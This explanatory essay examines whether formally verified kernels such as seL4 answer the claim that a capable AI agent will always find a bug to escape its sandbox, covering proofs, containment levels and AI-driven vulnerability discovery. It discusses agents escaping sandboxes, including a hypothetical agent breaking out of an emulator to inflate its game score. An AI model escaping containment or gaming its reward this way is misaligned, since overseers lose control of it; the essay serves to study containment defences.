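# Formally verified kernels and hypervisors as an answer to the claim that every sandbox has an exploitable bug

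## Kernels, hypervisors and machine-checked proof

A kernel is the most privileged part of an operating system. It controls memory and devices and keeps programs separate from one another. A hypervisor works one level below, running several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own operating system, and keeping them apart. Most software sandboxes (environments that limit what a program inside them can reach) depend on one or both, including the sandboxes in which companies run AI agents. Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a model of a program meets a precise specification. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. That kernel, also called seL4, is still the leading example, and it bears on an old belief in computer security that every software barrier has a security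 hole.

### How a processor keeps programs apart

Separation starts in the processor, which runs every instruction at a privilege level. The level determines which memory and which control registers (small stores that hold the processor's settings) the instruction can access. Arm processors, common in phones, have up to four levels. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which applications run at level 0, the operating system kernel at level 1, a hypervisor at level 2 and the machine's firmware at level 3. If an application tries to read a level 1 register, the processor blocks the attempt and passes control to more privileged code.

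Apart from resets and debugging, privilege rises only when the processor takes an exception, which suspends the running program and jumps to code called a handler. The kernel decides where its handlers are, because applications cannot access the register that holds their address. An application that needs something from the kernel, such as opening a file, makes a system call by executing a special instruction that causes an exception. Privilege rises, but execution resumes at an address the kernel chose, in kernel code that can examine the request. A guest operating system calls its hypervisor in the same way, through a hypercall. Applications cannot make hypercalls and have to go through their own kernel.

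Memory protection works by translating addresses. An application's instructions use virtual addresses, and a unit in the processor converts each one into a physical address, a location in the actual memory, before the access goes ahead. The unit looks up the conversion in page tables, which the kernel writes. Arm's companion guide on memory, also titled *Learn the architecture* (2019), describes the lookup. The tables divide the virtual addresses into blocks, often of 4 kilobytes. The upper digits of an address select a table entry, which holds the physical address of a block and its permissions, such as whether the program may write there. The lower digits give the position inside the block and pass through unchanged. Two programs can use the same virtual address and reach different memory because the kernel changes tables when it switches between them.

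If a program's table has no entry for a piece of physical memory, the program has no address that reaches it. If an entry exists but doesn't allow writing, the processor blocks any attempted write and raises an exception.

A virtual machine adds a second translation. The guest's kernel keeps its own page tables and runs at level 1 as if it controlled the whole machine, but those tables produce only intermediate addresses. The processor translates these again using tables that the hypervisor writes, and if the two sets differ on permissions, the stricter one applies. An attacker who fully controls a guest kernel can rewrite the first set but still can't reach anything that the second set leaves out. This lets two competing companies share one machine in a data centre without access to each other's data, an example from Arm's guide to virtualization (2019). The guide distinguishes standalone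 hypervisors such as Xen, which run directly on the hardware, from hosted ones such as KVM, which run within a host operating system. The host has full control of the machine, so with a hosted hypervisor, bugs in the host can also break the isolation.

### One flaw, and the size of the target

Kernel code sets all these restrictions by writing data: table entries, register settings, and the kernel's records of which program may use what. If an application can trick the kernel into writing a value of the attacker's choice into a page table, the page table will permit the access the attacker wants. File permissions, containers and system call filters depend on the same kernel, so the attacker can bypass them too. A hypervisor underneath would still confine the attacker until someone finds a comparable flaw in the hypervisor, which would expose every virtual machine on the computer.

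A system's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. In mainstream systems it is very large. The Linux kernel has some 20 million lines of code, and Heiser (2020) estimates in *The seL4 Microkernel* that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. File systems, network code and device drivers all run in the kernel with full privilege, so a serious bug in any of them can let sandboxed code escape.

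A microkernel leaves out nearly all of this. It keeps the means of dividing up memory and processor time and of passing messages between programs, while the file system and drivers run as ordinary programs, each isolated by its own page tables. seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code, about a two-thousandth of Linux. An attacker who takes over a network driver on such a system gains only the driver and whatever it had permission to use. Heiser, one of seL4's designers, cites a 2018 study in which his own group examined known Linux compromises rated "critical". The group estimated that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and brought another 55% below critical. This estimate comes from an interested party, and it covers only the effect of the design, not of any proof.

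Moving code out of the kernel does not always move it out of the trusted computing base. seL4 leaves decisions about memory allocation to a program outside the kernel, and Klein and colleagues point out that people must still trust that program. The separation does let people verify the program separately, relying on what has already been proved about the kernel.

The separation kernel takes the reduction further, and Rushby (1981) proposed it with proof in mind. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, he observed that many security problems disappear if each component of a system has its own computer and the only connections are a few known wires. A separation kernel's one task is to imitate that arrangement on a single processor so closely that no component can detect the difference. Unlike the virtual machine monitors of the time, it need not give each component an exact copy of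 the hardware, but it must provide communication channels between components in place of the wires.

Rushby's example was a minicomputer kernel from a British military research establishment. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data, and its designers kept it that small by leaving out features. Each program had a fixed region of memory and ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor, so the kernel needed no scheduler. The designers also banned direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor, because it bypassed that machine's memory protection.

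What would one have to prove about such a kernel? Take two programs, red and black, with no wires between them. For any state *s* of the real machine, let R(*s*) be the part that belongs to red and B(*s*) the part that belongs to black. Suppose the machine carries out an operation *op* on red's behalf. Rushby's method, which he named proof of separability, requires two equations to hold in every state:

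R(*op*(*s*)) = *op*ᵣ(R(*s*))

B(*op*(*s*)) = B(*s*)

Here *op*ᵣ is the operation that a private computer for red would have performed. By the first equation, red gets exactly the result it would have had on its own machine, and by the second, nothing changes for black. Four further conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. If the system has a permitted wire, the verifier cuts it in the model by replacing the shared object with two unconnected ones, and then tries to prove isolation. If the proof succeeds, the system had no other wire.

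Aircraft makers later adopted the design so that functions that used to run on separate computers could share one. Zhao (2015) writes in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* that such kernels are meant to be, among other things, small and simple enough for a rigorous proof.

Size matters so much because most of the work in a kernel proof goes into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation. One example is that every reference in the kernel points to an object of the expected type. The verifier must show that every operation in the kernel preserves this invariant, including operations that don't deal with those objects. Ten operations and ten invariants make a hundred things to prove, and doubling both makes four hundred. Klein and colleagues needed more than 150 invariants for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C, and nobody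 has a comparable proof for 20 million lines.

### Tests and proofs

A verified program has an implementation, which is the code itself, and a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the program is allowed to do. The specification is usually shorter than the code because it can leave out how the program does it. A proof of functional correctness shows that the specification allows every behaviour of the code.

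People write such proofs in a proof assistant; seL4's proofs use Isabelle/HOL. A person supplies the ideas, and the software checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects any step that does not follow. Heiser considers the assistant's correctness the least worrying assumption behind seL4, even though the assistant is a large program that could have bugs. His reason is that a comparatively small core, of some tens of thousands of lines, checks all the proofs, and it has already checked a great many from different fields.

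A test shows only how a program behaves on the input the tester chose. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second it would take about 10²² years to try them all. A proof applies to an arbitrary input and so covers every one, including those an attacker would think of but a tester would not. It covers everything in the mathematical model of the program and its machine, but nothing outside that model.

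seL4's own history gives some idea of the difference. Before the proof of the C code had begun in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects in it. The proof turned up another 144. This was no fair contest, as nobody had set out to test the kernel exhaustively. Still, most of the 144 were mundane: typing errors, misreadings of the specification, places that someone forgot to update. Klein and colleagues write that many would have been enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

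Verification has not replaced testing, even for seL4. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the developers run hundreds of tests for every change, partly to check code that the proofs do not cover and partly to check whether the specification describes the kernel they meant to build.

### A five-line example

Suppose a kernel has a 64-byte buffer, `buf`, and a function that copies `n` bytes into it from `src`. An application supplies `n` through a system call.

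```c
void copy_in(char *src, unsigned n) {
    unsigned i;
    for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = src[i];
}
```

A reasonable specification has two cases. If `n` is at most 64, the first `n` bytes of `buf` afterwards equal the first `n` bytes at `src`, and every other byte of the kernel's memory is unchanged. If `n` is greater than 64, no byte changes. The specification also requires that, before the function starts, `src` points to `n` readable bytes that do not overlap `buf`. Such a requirement is called a precondition.

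A tester who tries lengths of 0, 10 and 64 gets three correct copies. With a length of 65, the loop writes one byte past the end of `buf`, which is called a buffer overflow. Even a test of length 65 might pass if nothing uses the next byte in memory. But if that byte is part of the kernel's record of who may write to the disk, the application has changed its own permissions.

Now try to prove the function correct. The line that writes to `buf[i]` creates an obligation, namely to show that `i` is less than 64 whenever the program gets there. The loop condition supplies the fact that `i` is less than `n`. About `n` the prover knows nothing, since the number came from outside, and so it is left with this goal:

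*i* < *n* implies *i* < 64

The goal is false. Take `n` = 65 and `i` = 64. No amount of skill will get the proof past this point, and the failed goal shows fairly exactly what is missing. The repair is one line at the top of the function:

```c
    if (n > 64) return;
```

If `n` is greater than 64, the function now returns immediately and changes nothing, as the second case of the specification requires. Otherwise, *i* < *n* ≤ 64 inside the loop, so the obligation holds. The remaining step is to show that after `i` rounds, the first `i` bytes match and nothing else has changed. This loop invariant is true when `i` is 0, and each round preserves it. The loop ends because *n* − *i* drops by one each round, and `i` then equals `n`, which proves the first case. The proof covers all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit `n` and any contents of `src`.

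Adding "`n` is at most 64" to the precondition would have let the proof go through without changing the code, but callers would then have had to ensure that the condition held. That is often legitimate inside a kernel, provided someone proves that every caller complies. It is not legitimate at the boundary with applications, because the caller may be hostile. The seL4 proof allows user programs to do anything to the memory they can reach, so it covers malicious as well as ordinary behaviour. Missing checks on user-supplied input were among the main errors that Klein and colleagues found in their design during the first stage of the proof.

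The repaired function fully meets its specification, but the specification doesn't cover timing. Copying 60 bytes takes longer than copying two, so another program with a good enough clock could estimate `n`. If `n` were the length of a password, the function would leak part of a secret while behaving exactly as proved. This kind of leak is called a timing channel, and Heiser acknowledges that seL4's specification also leaves out timing.

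## The argument that every sandbox has an exploitable bug

The old belief that every barrier has a hole is more worrying when the program behind the barrier can search for the hole itself. Applied to AI agents, it becomes the inevitable-bug argument:

1. The trusted computing base of every software sandbox contains exploitable bugs.
2. A sufficiently capable agent that looks for these bugs will find at least one and work out how to use it.
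3. One is enough to get out.
4. Therefore no software sandbox can hold a sufficiently capable agent that tries to leave.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, gave evidence for the first premise. They searched a public vulnerability database for the common sandboxing and virtualization tools, and found that every major tool they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. The rate of new discoveries suggested that many more remained. They wrote that people could probably find and fix all the bugs that are easy enough for humans to detect, but they saw "no reason to think" that any of the tools would ever withstand a smarter-than-human attacker.

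The argument that every sandbox has an exploitable bug generalizes from past cases. The surveyed tools include VirtualBox, QEMU, the Chrome browser's sandbox and the sandboxing features of Linux and FreeBSD, and nobody had proved any of these correct. The survey is therefore good evidence about ordinary software but little evidence about a verified kernel.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by the same three authors, gives an example of why an agent might try to escape its sandbox without any ill will. Suppose developers train an agent to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number the game can store. If the software around the game stores scores in a larger format, the agent could score higher by breaking out of the console's emulator,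 and it would then be running code directly on a server.

Babcock and colleagues still considered containment useful for testing AI systems that nobody yet understands. They distinguished three levels of containment by how much each burdens the developers.

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small; simple and convenient | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
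| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Instruction-level emulation, specialized hardware, independent real-time supervision |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | Output limited to a few yes/no answers; computing only on encrypted data |

Heavy containment is the only level for which they require a strong theoretical reason to believe that nothing can get around it. They also doubt that developers in a competitive race would accept its drawbacks. A verified kernel fits this scheme awkwardly, since it offers a theoretical guarantee without a heavy loss of speed. They would class a reliable, fast mechanism that doesn't work with researchers' usual tools as medium containment until someone fixed the compatibility. This fairly describes seL4 for anyone whose machine learning software depends on Linux and a large graphics driver.

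### What AI systems can now find

In 2017 the second premise was a forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described what the model could do. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file.

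One copy found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

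The Linux results are more relevant to sandbox escape than flaws that only crash a machine. In several thousand scans, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. It did much better when it could already run code on the machine, as an agent in a sandbox can. It built nearly a dozen working exploits that chained two to four flaws to gain full control of the system. Some of these might fail inside a sandbox that filters system calls, because less of the kernel is reachable from there. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language, but could not exploit it.

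Carlini and colleagues expect that defences which work mainly by making attacks tedious will become considerably weaker, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay on the same development, says more bluntly that an agent "never gets bored". Carlini and colleagues think that hard barriers will keep their value, and they count memory address randomization as one, even though their own examples include ways around it.

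Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but others soon reported similar ones. In May the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Later that month Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws.

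Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629. The published entries include flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels and in software that runs containers and virtual machines. Because maintainers patch flaws much more slowly than the models find them, many sandboxes probably contain bugs that somebody already knows about.

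### The arithmetic

Let *N* be the number of exploitable bugs in a sandbox's trusted computing base, and let *q* be the probability that an attacker finds and manages to use any particular one. The attacker misses a given bug with probability 1 − *q*. If the bugs are independent, the attacker misses all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which gives:

P(break) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

| Exploitable bugs (*N*) | Weak attacker (*q* = 0.05) | Strong attacker (*q* = 0.5) |
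|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 23% | 97% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

These values of *N* and *q* are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones, but the table shows why better AI is a problem for ordinary sandboxes. With 20 bugs, *q* must stay under about 1 in 2,000 to keep the chance of a break below 1%, and each improvement in AI bug-finding raises *q*. Removing three quarters of the bugs helps a lot against the weak attacker but hardly at all against the strong one.

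The independence assumption is doubtful. An attacker who misses one bug may well miss others like it. In the extreme case, an attacker finds either every bug or none, and the chance of a break is *q* no matter how many bugs there are. The formula may therefore overstate the danger when *N* is large. The bottom row is unaffected because it has no bugs to find.

Babcock and colleagues proposed compensating for imperfect barriers by stacking several different ones and adding intrusion detection. If the weak attacker gets through each barrier 64% of the time, and the barriers are independent, it gets through three in a row only 26% of the time. Against the strong attacker, three barriers are hardly better than one unless someone notices the attack and stops it in time.

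That leaves reducing *N* to zero, and there are two ways to try. One is to find every bug. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. The team had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it expects no wholly new kinds, because people designed Firefox in modules that people can reason about. Finding every bug is a serious alternative to proof and works on existing software, but like any testing, it cannot show that no bugs remain. Carlini and colleagues report a flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library, that every reviewer and automated test had missed for 16 years. New code can also bring new bugs, and Mozilla's team warns that AI-written code could become too complex for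 people to understand.

Formal verification is the other approach. It reduces *N*, not *q*, by proving that a whole class of bugs is absent. But *N* counts every exploitable flaw in the trusted computing base, including flaws in the processor and in any code the proof does not cover. If three such flaws remain, the strong attacker still gets through 88% of the time.

### The reply from verified kernels

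Writers on AI safety noticed seL4 early. Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Klein borrowed a distinction from John Rushby, who had proposed the separation kernel, between uncertainty about whether a system is perfect and uncertainty about what the physical world will do to it. A system is perfect if its designers captured every requirement and implemented it without error. Verification raises the probability of perfection, though never to certainty, and it can't prevent a machine from overheating or being physically destroyed.

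If *c* is the probability that *N* in the formula is zero, then the chance of a break through a bug is at most 1 − *c*, for any value of *q*. Someone who is 95% confident that a verified system has no exploitable bugs should put the risk at no more than 5%, even against a superhuman attacker. For an ordinary kernel, *c* is close to zero, so the bound is close to 1 and useless. Justifying a figure for *c* is hard because the proof supplies only part of the justification. The rest depends on how well the specification matches what people need and how well the hardware model matches what the machine does.

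Klein was much less hopeful about verifying an AI system itself. If a system's behaviour is truly unexpected, he said, then by definition nobody can verify that it is safe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues similarly, and quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's remark that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise physics. Most of this does not weaken the case for a verified kernel, because the seL4 proof does not depend on predicting what the sandboxed program will do. Goertzel's point does apply in a more mundane way, because hardware can behave differently from what a proof assumes. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that attackers had corrupted memory from inside a JavaScript interpreter by running computations that made the hardware misbehave.

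In a forum thread titled *seL4, secure operating system kernel is being open-sourced*, participants discussed using seL4 to contain an AI, about five weeks before the source code release that Gernot Heiser (2014) announced on 29 July 2014. One participant thought that seL4, with a provably correct operating system on top, would be the perfect base for a boxed AI. Another objected that the proof covers only what the specification describes, so the specification might be insecure or an attacker might use a side channel (a leak through something like timing or power use). The reply was that the proof still achieves a "massive compression" of the attack surface, leaving only the specification to get wrong. Someone then suggested taking bets on when the first security hole would appear, adding that OpenBSD's had taken a few years.

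Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, accept most of the inevitable-bug argument but exempt systems that have been proven safe. They expect malicious AI systems to find and exploit vulnerabilities wherever such a proof is missing, but no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They cite seL4 as evidence that people can build provably safe systems "with gargantuan effort", and want AI to take over that work while people keep control of the specifications. They also want hardware that runs only programs that come with a proof of safety.

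Their case looks weakest on specifications. They call it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That may be easy to write, but the proof would also need a model of the computer that includes every means of access. The objection from 2014 was that a specification can leave some out. An attacker who steals valid credentials would satisfy the requirement as stated.

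The news about Mythos Preview revived the argument on internet forums in 2026. Supporters of seL4 called it unhackable for all practical purposes. They said that the functional correctness proof eliminates implementation bugs, and that the definitions of integrity and confidentiality are short enough to check by hand. Sceptics replied that seL4 is a small, specialized kernel on top of unreliable hardware, that devices with DMA can bypass it, and that almost all the software people use is unverified and would be enormously expensive to replace. The supporters were mostly talking about the kernel and the sceptics about the whole computer, so both could be largely right. In an article on seL4 for a reliability magazine, Heiser (2026) makes a more careful claim than "unhackable", calling it the most solid foundation for reliable systems.

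### What evidence could decide it

The theorems rule out certain bugs, provided their assumptions hold. An exploitable implementation bug in code the proof covers, on hardware that meets those assumptions, would reveal an error in the proof or its checking and badly weaken the reply. A bug in an unproved version of the same kernel would not contradict the theorem, but it would still help the agent, and it would lower *c* for anyone who had not checked which version they were running. Failed attempts to break in are weaker evidence than a single success, and their weight depends on the attackers' skill and how much of the system they could reach.

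Experiments on processors and memory chips can show whether a program can make a proof's assumptions false using only ordinary instructions. Trials of complete systems test whether a verified kernel still protects anything once engineers have added drivers, networking and a guest operating system. Cost records can show whether anyone can afford to use a verified kernel.

Another weakness of the argument is that its premises concern bugs, but an agent may not need a bug to get beyond its limits. Records of what agents have done are evidence on this point. If agents mostly get beyond their limits by using network access or passwords that somebody gave them, even a kernel with *N* = 0 would have stopped few of them.

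## What the seL4 theorems say

The seL4 proofs link four descriptions of the kernel, each to the next. The abstract specification describes what every system call does but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third and fourth descriptions are the C code and the machine code that the processor runs. Two security theorems, on integrity and confidentiality, apply to the abstract specification. The proofs appeared separately from 2009 on, and *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) brings them together.

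### From specification to C

The scheduler is the part of the kernel that decides which thread (a running sequence of instructions) gets the processor next. The abstract specification describes it in only a few lines, which allow the kernel to pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification requires the kernel to search queues of threads from the highest priority down and take the first one that is ready, with threads of equal priority taking turns. The C code implements these queues as linked lists, in which each record holds the addresses of its neighbours.

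The queues duplicate information from each thread's record because searching every record would be slow. The verifier must therefore prove that the two copies always agree. If they could differ, the kernel might run a thread that was not ready, which the abstract specification does not allow.

The executable specification began as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. The developers ran real programs against it in a simulator and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle. A translation error would not weaken the result, because the proofs concern only the translated version. The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, partly for speed and partly because Haskell needs supporting software much larger than seL4.

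The relation that the proofs establish between two levels is refinement. Call a sequence of states that a system can go through a behaviour. A concrete system *C* refines an abstract system *A* if, as far as user programs can observe, every behaviour of *C* is also a behaviour of *A*:

beh(*C*) ⊆ beh(*A*)

Nobody can list all the behaviours of a kernel, so the proof works one step at a time, by a method called forward simulation. The verifier defines a relation *R* between abstract states σ and concrete states *s*. *R*(σ, *s*) means that σ correctly describes *s*; for instance, a set of ready threads in σ has the same members as a linked list in *s*. Then the verifier proves, for every operation:

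if *R*(σ, *s*) and *s* → *s*′, then there is a σ′ with σ → σ′ and *R*(σ′, *s*′)

If the code and the specification are in matching states, then for any step the code takes, the specification can take a step after which their states still match. So if the starting states match, every run of the code, however long, has a matching run of the specification.

This is why safety properties proved of the specification also hold for the code. Suppose someone proves that the specification never reaches a state in which one program can write to another's private memory. If the code could reach such a state in a thousand steps, then by simulation the specification could reach a matching state in a thousand steps, with the same forbidden access. That would contradict the proof, so the code can never reach such a state. People can therefore reason about the short specification and apply the result to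 the long program.

Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that the C code refines the abstract specification, by showing that the C code refines an executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. They also had to prove that the code never fails, since a program that stopped would produce no forbidden behaviour. Failure here means a deliberate kernel panic, an access to an invalid address, or any operation the C standard leaves undefined.

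### Why memory errors cannot survive the proof

If the earlier five-line copying function, without its length check, were part of seL4, a length of 65 would make the loop overwrite one byte of a neighbouring object, which the specification forbids. No step of the specification leads to a state that matches the damaged one, so the simulation proof would fail at this function. Any buffer overflow that alters kernel data departs from the specification, so the verifier doesn't need a separate rule against overflows.

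A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds address 0, which by convention means "nothing here". Wherever the C code uses a pointer, the tool that translates the code into Isabelle requires a proof that the address is not zero and is properly aligned. That proof relies on the kernel's invariants, which include that no object sits at address 0 and that kernel objects never overlap. Other invariants cover types, the shape of lists, and behavior specific to seL4. For example, if the kernel holds a capability for replying to a thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

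A capability is an unforgeable token, kept by the kernel, that gives a program specific rights over a specific object. seL4 uses capabilities for nearly everything, including free memory, which makes it particularly hard to prove that no references to a deleted object remain when the kernel reuses its memory. A leftover reference would point to unrelated data, possibly chosen by an attacker. This is a common and dangerous kind of bug in C programs.

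Before reusing a block, seL4 makes one quick check. It keeps a tree that records which capabilities came from which, and it looks at whether the block's own capability has any children there. Simplified, the proof that this check is enough depends on three invariants:

- If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
- Every capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's capability.
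- If object *x* refers to object *y*, then *y* leads back to *x*, directly or indirectly.

If the block's capability has no children, no capabilities exist to objects inside the block, so those objects contain no references. If something elsewhere still referred to one of them, the last invariant would require that object to lead back to whatever referred to it, which is impossible for an object without references. So nothing refers to the old objects, and the kernel can safely reuse the memory. The verifier must also show that deletion preserves all the invariants this argument uses.

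Klein and colleagues also proved that every system call finishes, so no argument an application passes can put the kernel in an endless loop. According to the seL4 Foundation, functional correctness also rules out memory leaks and arithmetic exceptions.

### Integrity

Functional correctness alone doesn't make a kernel secure, because code that follows its specification exactly will have any security holes the specification has. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) mentions that an earlier proof had exposed a few access control violations in seL4's specification. They came from rights that made little sense, such as read-only capabilities to threads, and the developers removed those rights.

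The integrity theorem concerns a policy, which is a graph. Each node is a label for one component of the system, such as a program with all its memory, and each arrow is a right that one component has over another. The rights include Read, Write, Send and Receive, and also Grant, which allows a program to send capabilities along with its messages. Suppose the kernel handles a call from component *a*, and this takes the system from state *s* to state *s*′. Then for every object *x*:

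if *s*(*x*) ≠ *s*′(*x*), the policy gives *a* authority to change *x* in that way

Component *a* may change its own objects however it likes, but it may change other objects only in a few listed ways, of which message passing is the main one. Threads exchange messages through kernel objects called endpoints. If a thread is waiting at an endpoint to which *a* can send, a call by *a* may fill that thread's registers and message buffer and set it running, but may not change anything else that belongs to the thread.

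A companion theorem, authority confinement, rules out an attacker first gaining rights beyond the policy and then using them in a later call. If all the rights in the system are within the policy before a call, they are still within it afterwards, so the condition for applying the integrity theorem holds again at the next call. Integrity is also transitive, so the guarantee for one call extends to any number of calls in a row. Both theorems also hold for the C code by refinement, and the proof revealed no further violations.

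The theorems hold only for certain policies. The running component must not have complete control over any component with a different label, since it could then make that component act for it. If one component can send capabilities to another, the policy must treat the two as a single component. Because a device can interrupt the processor while any thread is running, the policy must let the running component deliver the resulting message.

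Real systems usually contain at least one component that breaks these rules. Sewell and colleagues use the example of a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. Its router is an unverified Linux system that can access only one of the secret networks. A small manager program starts and stops routers and has access to everything. The theorems cover the router but not the manager, whose code needs separate verification. A program that creates and supervises sandboxes for AI agents would be in the manager's position.

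### Confidentiality

Integrity limits what a component can change, and confidentiality limits what it can learn. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, proved confidentiality for the C code as a form of noninterference. Write *s* ≈ᵤ *t* if the states *s* and *t* look alike to component *u*, meaning that everything *u* is allowed to observe is the same in both. Let component *a* be running in both states. The core of the theorem is:

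if *s* ≈ᵤ *t*, *s* → *s*′ and *t* → *t*′, then *s*′ ≈ᵤ *t*′

Two conditions apply. The states must agree on whose turn it is to run, now and later. If the policy lets information flow from *a* to *u*, the states must also look alike to *a*, since *a* may pass what it observes to *u*.

Suppose a program called the vault holds a password, which is "red" in *s* and "blue" in *t*, and the two states are otherwise identical. The policy allows no flow from the vault to *u*. When the vault runs, it may do different things in the two cases, but the resulting states still look the same to *u*. When *u* runs, it starts with the same view in both cases and ends with the same view in both. After any number of steps, *u*'s view is the same whichever password the vault holds, so no computation by *u* can distinguish "red" from "blue". Rushby's equation for the black program, B(*op*(*s*)) = B(*s*), expressed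 the same idea for components with no connection. The seL4 version allows connections, including indirect ones. For example, a policy may let information pass from the vault to a filter and from the filter to *u*, but not directly from the vault to *u*.

Confidentiality is harder than integrity to carry down to code, because it compares two runs and refinement deals with one at a time. The abstract scheduler, for example, may pick any ready thread. Code that picked one thread when a secret bit was 0 and another when it was 1 would still refine that specification, but it would reveal the bit to any program that could see which thread had run. The formula above rules this out because it must hold for every possible *s*′ and *t*′. If the specification left open a choice that *u* could see, two identical states could lead to different views, and the theorem would be false of the specification.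 Verifiers therefore have to remove such choices from the specification before they can prove the theorem. The code can take only steps that the specification allows, so the property then holds for the code too.

Confidentiality also requires a stricter setup. According to the seL4 Foundation, it holds between the domains of a special scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. Each domain is a group of threads that gets the processor for fixed periods in a fixed order, whether or not it has work to do. Under ordinary priorities, a low-priority program runs only when the others are idle, so the fact that it is running reveals that they are idle. Two programs in the same domain have no confidentiality guarantee against each other, even if they share no memory.

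Both theorems also require the system to start in a state that matches the policy. Developers can specify the intended distribution of capabilities in a language called capDL. In the configurations that support it, a verified program sets up the system to match at boot.

### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof ended at the C code, so it did not rule out bugs introduced by the compiler. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) cites a testing study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. One possible remedy was CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. When the seL4 team first compiled the kernel with CompCert, the kernel crashed because the instructions for linking its pieces into one file relied on behavior specific to GCC, the usual compiler. The seL4 and CompCert proofs might also have interpreted C differently,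 particularly where kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard.

The team chose translation validation instead, which leaves the compiler alone and checks its output. Sewell and colleagues illustrate the method with a function that returns (*i* + *j*) / 2. GCC turns it into three instructions: add two registers, shift the sum right by one bit, and return. A second proof assistant, HOL4, contains a detailed model of the Arm instruction set that researchers have tested extensively against real processors. Using this model, a tool called a decompiler works out what the three instructions compute:

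avg(*r*₀, *r*₁) = (*r*₁ + *r*₀) >>> 1

Here >>> is the shift, and the decompiler also produces a proof that the instructions compute exactly this. An automatic solver then looks for inputs on which the C version and the decompiled version give different results. It works with the formulas rather than trying inputs one by one, so if it shows that no such inputs exist, the two versions agree on every input. Loops need an additional argument by induction. The tool checks the kernel one function at a time.

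The results depended on how aggressively GCC optimized the code.

| | Optimization level 1 | Optimization level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions compared | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof attempt failed | 0 | 18 |
| Outside the method's reach | 26 | 62 |

At level 1, the tool proved every function that the C proof had covered. Of the 26 functions it could not handle, 21 control the hardware directly, and the C proof had also left those out. seL4 normally uses level 2, and level 1 makes system calls 15 to 20% slower. Most of the 18 failures at level 2 occurred because GCC had rearranged loops so much that the tool could no longer match them up. The researchers found no compiler bugs.

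Where the check succeeds, nobody has to trust the compiler or the linker. The compiler needn't even obey the C standard, as long as its output matches the mathematical version of the code that the other proofs use. People must instead trust the Arm model, the solvers and some unproved conversion steps. The result is therefore not a single theorem in Isabelle, although it fits logically with the others. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (Sewell, 2014) describes work on repeating the check inside Isabelle, but its example proof was still incomplete. *The seL4 verification project* (Trustworthy Systems) lists translation proofs for one 32-bit Arm architecture and for 64-bit RISC-V.

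### An agent with two capabilities

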